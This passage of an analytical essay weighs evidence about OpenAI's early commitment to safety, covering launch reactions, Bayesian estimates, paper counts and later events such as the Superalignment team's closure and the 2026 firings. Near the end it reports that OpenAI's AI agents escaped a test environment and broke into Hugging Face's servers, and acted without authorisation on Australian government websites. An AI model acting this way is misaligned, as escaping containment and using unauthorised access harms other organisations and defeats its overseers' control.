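Constantin advised outsiders to suspend judgement, describing OpenAI as a group of bright people with some ideas and money to play with, whose results could be "anywhere from great to nonsense". OpenAI had published so little on safety by April 2017 that no one could reasonably say much more.

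### Reactions to the launch, and a survey

MIRI welcomed OpenAI on the day it launched. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had been talking to Altman and Brockman while they assembled their team. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), he wrote that they had shown a keen interest in ensuring AI had a positive impact, and that he looked forward to working with them. He was optimistic that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research as well as capabilities research.

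People who followed MIRI's work were more divided. In online discussions that week, one person complained that the founders didn't seem to know what they were doing, and another responded to the news by increasing a quarterly donation to MIRI by 5% of income. A more hopeful commenter thought OpenAI and MIRI might work closely enough for safety research to gain on the rest of the field, and wrote that this could be really good but it was too early to tell.

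The philosopher Patrick Lin, who had asked who would define a good outcome for humanity, told MIT Technology Review (2015) that some of OpenAI's backers were known for libertarian views, which the wider public might not share. He also questioned the ethics of Tesla's decision to test unfinished self-driving software on public roads. Musk, one of OpenAI's co-chairs, ran Tesla, so the decision was evidence of how he had weighed other people's safety against releasing a product.

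Lin's objection does not depend on superintelligence or a hard takeoff, and it would still apply if alignment were solved technically. It was also more accurate than he could have known, because Altman had privately proposed leaving the hardest decisions about AGI to five people. Hoffman and Larks said little about who would make such decisions at OpenAI.

Unlike the other reviewers and critics, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute compared OpenAI with the rest of the field. In 2017 he tried to identify every active project that aimed at AGI. He found 45 and recorded features such as size, stated goals, whether they published code and whether they worked on safety. OpenAI was one of the three largest, along with DeepMind and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme. Most of the 45 were not active on safety.

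OpenAI had a safety team and had published several papers, so it compares well with that group. But many of the projects were tiny, which makes the comparison an easy one. Larks admired the survey but similarly criticized it for doing too little to separate serious contenders such as DeepMind from small projects. The answer to a yes-or-no question about safety also doesn't show whether a laboratory has two safety researchers or twenty.

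### What people said later

In November 2021 Soares struck out his optimistic sentence about OpenAI and explained why. As far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" but had written only from the optimism. His wording had also suggested that he hoped for more capabilities research. He had meant that OpenAI would mainly do capabilities research, but that he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too.

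The note makes the friendliest public judgment from 2015 less reliable. Soares, the head of MIRI, had hoped to work with OpenAI, so he had a reason to be polite, and others in the field may have had the same reason. But he was recalling this six years later, when his view of OpenAI may have become more negative, and he marked the memory as uncertain. The safest reading is that he had mixed feelings at the launch and published only the positive ones.

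Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was much harsher. In October 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people behind it had done mattered much in comparison. He thought the launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Altman has credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

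In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said the founders had worried that a secret elite would get hold of AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. He therefore considered openness exactly the wrong ideal, and he recalled being alarmed in 2015. Scott Alexander had published much the same argument within a week of the launch, so it is not hindsight, but he was less certain than Yudkowsky and ended with doubts.

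Readers argued about the tweet in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021). One person gave three reasons to agree with Yudkowsky. OpenAI had encouraged the belief that researchers should share their work with everyone, which would make it harder for a laboratory to be cautious later. It had increased the number of leading AGI laboratories from one to two, which made coordination harder. And by publishing its work on large language models, it had shown other companies what was possible and how to profit from it. The same person admitted that much of this would probably have happened eventually, and that Musk would have done about as much harm by founding DeepMind if OpenAI had come first.

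Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One wrote that countries barely manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and that AI is harder because it costs less to develop and moves faster. Another argued that it was useful to have an organisation that cared about safety and also built advanced systems, because people who only theorise about safety never find out whether they are right.

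One commenter defended openness by comparing it with arms control. The United States and Russia could agree to reduce their nuclear weapons partly because each could check what the other was doing. Similarly, the commenter argued, a laboratory that knows its rivals always publish can spend time on alignment, since it will never be more than a few weeks or months behind. The critic replied that the leading laboratories could share information with one another, and nobody else, when AGI was close. The commenter answered that such trust takes years to build, so the laboratories should start building it while the stakes were low.

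The language models are the strongest part of the case against OpenAI in that debate, but they came after the period Larks and Hoffman were judging. In 2017 Hoffman could cite a rivalry with DeepMind, some free software and a large grant. He had warned readers that he might change his mind as he learned more.

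## Do a small team and few papers show weak commitment?

By July 2017, OpenAI had two people whose main job was safety research, and its staff had written or co-written four safety papers. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI's commitment than it looks, because a new laboratory that cared a great deal about safety could easily have had a similar record. Commitment here means being willing to give up speed, money or prestige for safety when they conflict.

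Sceptics can point out that Altman told Musk in June 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but two years later it was the main job of under 4% of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had no general difficulty hiring. It grew from nine founding staff to 45 people in thirteen months and paid some researchers very well.

A more charitable explanation is that hardly anyone did safety research for a living in 2016, and that OpenAI had to build a laboratory before it had many systems to make safe. Its two safety researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were also unusually influential. In December 2016 the Bayesian Investor Blog (2016) described OpenAI as "quietly shifting in a more MIRI-like direction" and gave Christiano some of the credit, though its author was very unsure how big the shift was. Amodei and Christiano's paper on human preferences became the basis of a standard technique, but of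 the four papers, it was the only one the safety team wrote at OpenAI.

### How far should the evidence move a reader?

Nineteen months after its launch, OpenAI had no more than three safety researchers among about 55 staff. Under Bayes' rule, how strongly this suggests weak commitment depends on how much more likely such a small safety team would be at an uncommitted laboratory than at a committed one. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

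Suppose 80% of committed laboratories would have a team this small at that age, and 90% of uncommitted ones would. Someone who began with even odds that OpenAI was committed should now put the chance at

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.47

The small team lowers this person's estimate from 50% to 47%. A sceptic might think that only 30% of committed laboratories would have so few safety researchers. With that figure, the estimate would fall from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90) = 25%.

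The table gives the result for readers with different starting points. The chance of a small team at an uncommitted laboratory is 90% throughout.

| Chance of a small team at a committed laboratory | Reader who starts at 20% | Reader who starts at 50% | Reader who starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 60% | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| 30% | 8% | 25% | 57% |

In the top row, learning the team's size doesn't change whether people trust OpenAI, so their disagreement must come from something else, such as their views of Altman's character or the effects of competition. In the bottom row, the team's size matters a good deal. Whether it shows weak commitment therefore depends largely on how many safety researchers a committed laboratory could have hired by mid-2017.

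The small number of papers adds very little to the evidence from the small team. A laboratory with two safety researchers will publish few safety papers whatever its leaders want, so it would be a mistake to count the team and the papers as separate signs. A sceptic might start with a 50% probability that the laboratory was committed to safety, and think each sign three times as likely at an uncommitted one. Counting the signs separately would multiply the odds of commitment by 1/3 twice and lower the probability to 10%, while counting them as one would lower it only to 25%.

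### How OpenAI compared with other groups

The whole field of AI safety was very small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. They spent about $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and the forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million. OpenAI spent $11.2 million on all its work in 2016, more than those organisations' combined spending that year.

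AI Impacts assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The costs below are its staff estimates multiplied by that figure, except for MIRI, whose budget is known.

| Group | Technical safety researchers, end of 2016 | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | $1.75 million |
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 4 | $0.9 million to $1.2 million |
| OpenAI | 0.5 to 1.5 | $0.15 million to $0.45 million |
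| Google Brain | 0.5 to 1.5 | $0.15 million to $0.45 million |

The Future of Humanity Institute, which did more strategy and philosophy than technical work, spent about $1.4 million in 2016, some of it on dangers other than AI. The estimate for OpenAI is lower than the two people it had, apparently because it counts only part of Amodei's time. All the company estimates are rough and based on conversations with researchers.

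OpenAI's team was smaller than DeepMind's, but DeepMind was a far bigger organisation. Two safety researchers at $300,000 each would have cost OpenAI $600,000 in 2017, or 2.1% of its spending. Four at DeepMind would have cost $1.2 million, or about 0.3% of its expenses of $442 million. If DeepMind doubled its group that year, the share would still have been about 0.5%. By this measure OpenAI gave safety several times as much weight as its main rival did, though both may have given it too little.

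DeepMind's hiring also weakens the charitable explanation. Most of its safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016, so a laboratory that wanted safety researchers could find at least a few. But several of the field's key researchers moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from non-profits and universities, and AI Impacts warned that these moves raised spending more than output. Hiring two people from MIRI would have doubled OpenAI's safety team without increasing the number of people working on safety.

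MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven researchers, so OpenAI could probably have had four or five safety researchers, but not easily twenty. The middle row of the earlier table is therefore the most reasonable, and someone who started with even odds should end up at about 40%.

### Counts of safety papers

Comparing papers is harder, because people disagree about which ones are safety research. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists about 360 papers and reports that 17 organisations with a safety focus produced between 2016 and 2020, an average of roughly four per organisation per year. OpenAI's four papers in its first two years amount to half that rate, but the average also includes strategy and policy work and later years, when the field was larger.

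Over the full five years, OpenAI was one of the four largest contributors to technical safety research in the database, along with DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. OpenAI's first two years were therefore a poor guide to how much it would later publish on safety.

Riedel and Deibel planned to compare how each organisation's output changed over time, but did not publish the comparison. They found that technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, could not explain the fall, and lost some confidence in the data. They also warned that measuring research by counting papers or citations has "massive" drawbacks.

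Their rules would treat OpenAI's early papers oddly. They left out papers that people would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI, which could exclude both papers on adversarial examples and halve OpenAI's total. They also split the credit for each paper equally among the organisations on their list, so DeepMind would get half the credit for the human-preferences paper. Only one of the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave OpenAI as an affiliation, but OpenAI could get most or all of the credit because Google Brain and Stanford are not on the list.

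Jacob Steinhardt, another of those six authors, objected in a comment that judging papers by their motivation favours organisations with a reputation for safety. He pointed out that the database included much of DeepMind's research on adversarial examples but left out very similar work from elsewhere. Riedel agreed that this bias was possible and would have dealt with it by dropping most of the DeepMind papers too. Either way, OpenAI's total depends on a decision about adversarial examples that is unrelated to how much OpenAI cared about safety.

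*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. That is about ten per company per year, five times OpenAI's early rate. But the companies had also grown much larger, so the higher rate does not necessarily show more commitment.

The share of OpenAI's early papers that dealt with safety looks respectable compared with machine learning in general. As late as 2019, fewer than one in two hundred papers at three of the field's largest conferences were about AI safety. Between two and four of the 30 papers known from OpenAI's first two years were about it.

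### Better evidence of commitment

Some facts would separate committed laboratories from uncommitted ones more clearly than the size of the team does.

One measure of commitment is how many new posts went to safety. Hiring is a better guide to what a laboratory wants next than its total staff, which reflects who was available when it started. In January 2017 OpenAI announced 22 new full-time staff, including former interns, and Christiano was the only one whose main job was safety. This supports the sceptics a little. It would help more to know how many safety posts OpenAI was trying to fill, because posts left empty for lack of good candidates would suggest more commitment than having no posts at all.

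The share of computing that goes to safety can also show how committed a lab is to it, but it would have been a poor test in 2017. One training run for the human-preferences paper used about $25 of computing, so OpenAI could have given the safety team all the computing it asked for without inconveniencing anyone. The share began to matter once safety researchers needed to experiment on very large models and had to compete with product teams for scarce chips.

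The power to stop a release is a better test of OpenAI's commitment in its early years than the size of its team or the number of its papers. Altman had proposed a rule requiring the board's consent for dangerous releases, but OpenAI's bylaws left it out. A shortage of researchers cannot explain the omission, since adopting the rule would have taken almost no money or effort. The omission is therefore stronger evidence of weak commitment than the small team is, unless the rule was in a contract or resolution that has never been made public.

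The best evidence of commitment would be a kept promise that required substantial resources. Suppose 40% of committed laboratories, but only 5% of uncommitted ones, would give a fifth of their resources to safety for several years. Someone who started with even odds and saw a laboratory do this should be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89% confident that it was committed. If the laboratory hadn't done this, their confidence should be 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) = 39%. Never making such a promise is therefore only weak evidence against commitment, since many committed laboratories would not make one either.

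OpenAI made no such promise in its first two years. A fifth of its 2016 spending would have been $2.2 million, enough to make its safety programme bigger than MIRI.

### What OpenAI did later

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman said in the announcement that OpenAI's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had "never been stronger". Mira Murati took charge of research, products and partnerships, and Altman made safety a key part of her job. Amodei's project became Anthropic. Christiano, the other member of the 2017 safety team, left around the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

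In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then to this research over four years. Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

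Nobody had defined how to measure the 20%, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources listed three possible meanings: 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by the technology newsletter Tech Brew, put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%. This falls short of the first two meanings but fits the third. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had until 2027 to deliver, though it closed the team that was supposed to use the computing. A promise that allows this argument is much weaker evidence than the one in the example above, even before anyone checks whether OpenAI kept it.

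Leike wrote after resigning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and replied that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also said it had moved Leike's team into its wider research organisation to keep the researchers from being isolated. Amodei had made a similar point in 2017, saying that safety researchers had to work at the forefront of AI. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but outsiders can no longer count safety staff once they are spread across a company.

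Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April. He said about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August. Those who had left included John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI and co-author of *Concrete Problems*. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". At the 2026 trial, Zico Kolter said about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. The company grew in between, but much of the difference probably comes from how each man defined safety work. Kokotajlo meant people working on the long-term dangers of AGI, while Kolter's total presumably includes those who make current products safer.

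In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed another group and moved its seven staff elsewhere. Josh Achiam, who had led it since 2024, became "chief futurist". The group's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees, according to a TechCrunch article that Ftrain quotes. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about safety research, even though the name suggests that OpenAI had ended a second alignment research team.

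The dismissals of October 2026 are more serious, and the facts are disputed. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the firings on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides.

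Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

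OpenAI has not published the details of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule. A company that takes safety seriously still has to protect its secrets and might dismiss people who don't. It would also have a strong reason to explain itself, because other safety staff will wonder what they are allowed to tell an outside evaluator.

By then, OpenAI was publishing far more on safety than in 2017. *Research and releases*, a page on its safety work, lists 56 items, compared with nine publications in OpenAI's first two years. They include studies of whether a model's written reasoning helps people to oversee it, a method for detecting rule-breaking from a model's internal activity, and a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports. Some of the 56 are not research, such as policy statements and a response to its agents' unauthorised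 activity on Australian government websites. Altman's attitude is less clear. Tech Brew quotes him as saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The size of the early team was a poor guide to what happened later. The team grew from two researchers in 2017 to about 25 people by 2024, not counting safety staff on other teams. The missing rule in the bylaws was a better guide, because the computing promise of 2023 had a similar flaw. In both cases the leaders expressed a strong intention but created no means of enforcing it. Two cases eight years apart are weak evidence of a pattern, especially since OpenAI gained a for-profit arm and billions of dollars from Microsoft in between. Reporters are also more likely to cover resignations and broken promises than years of ordinary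 safety work.
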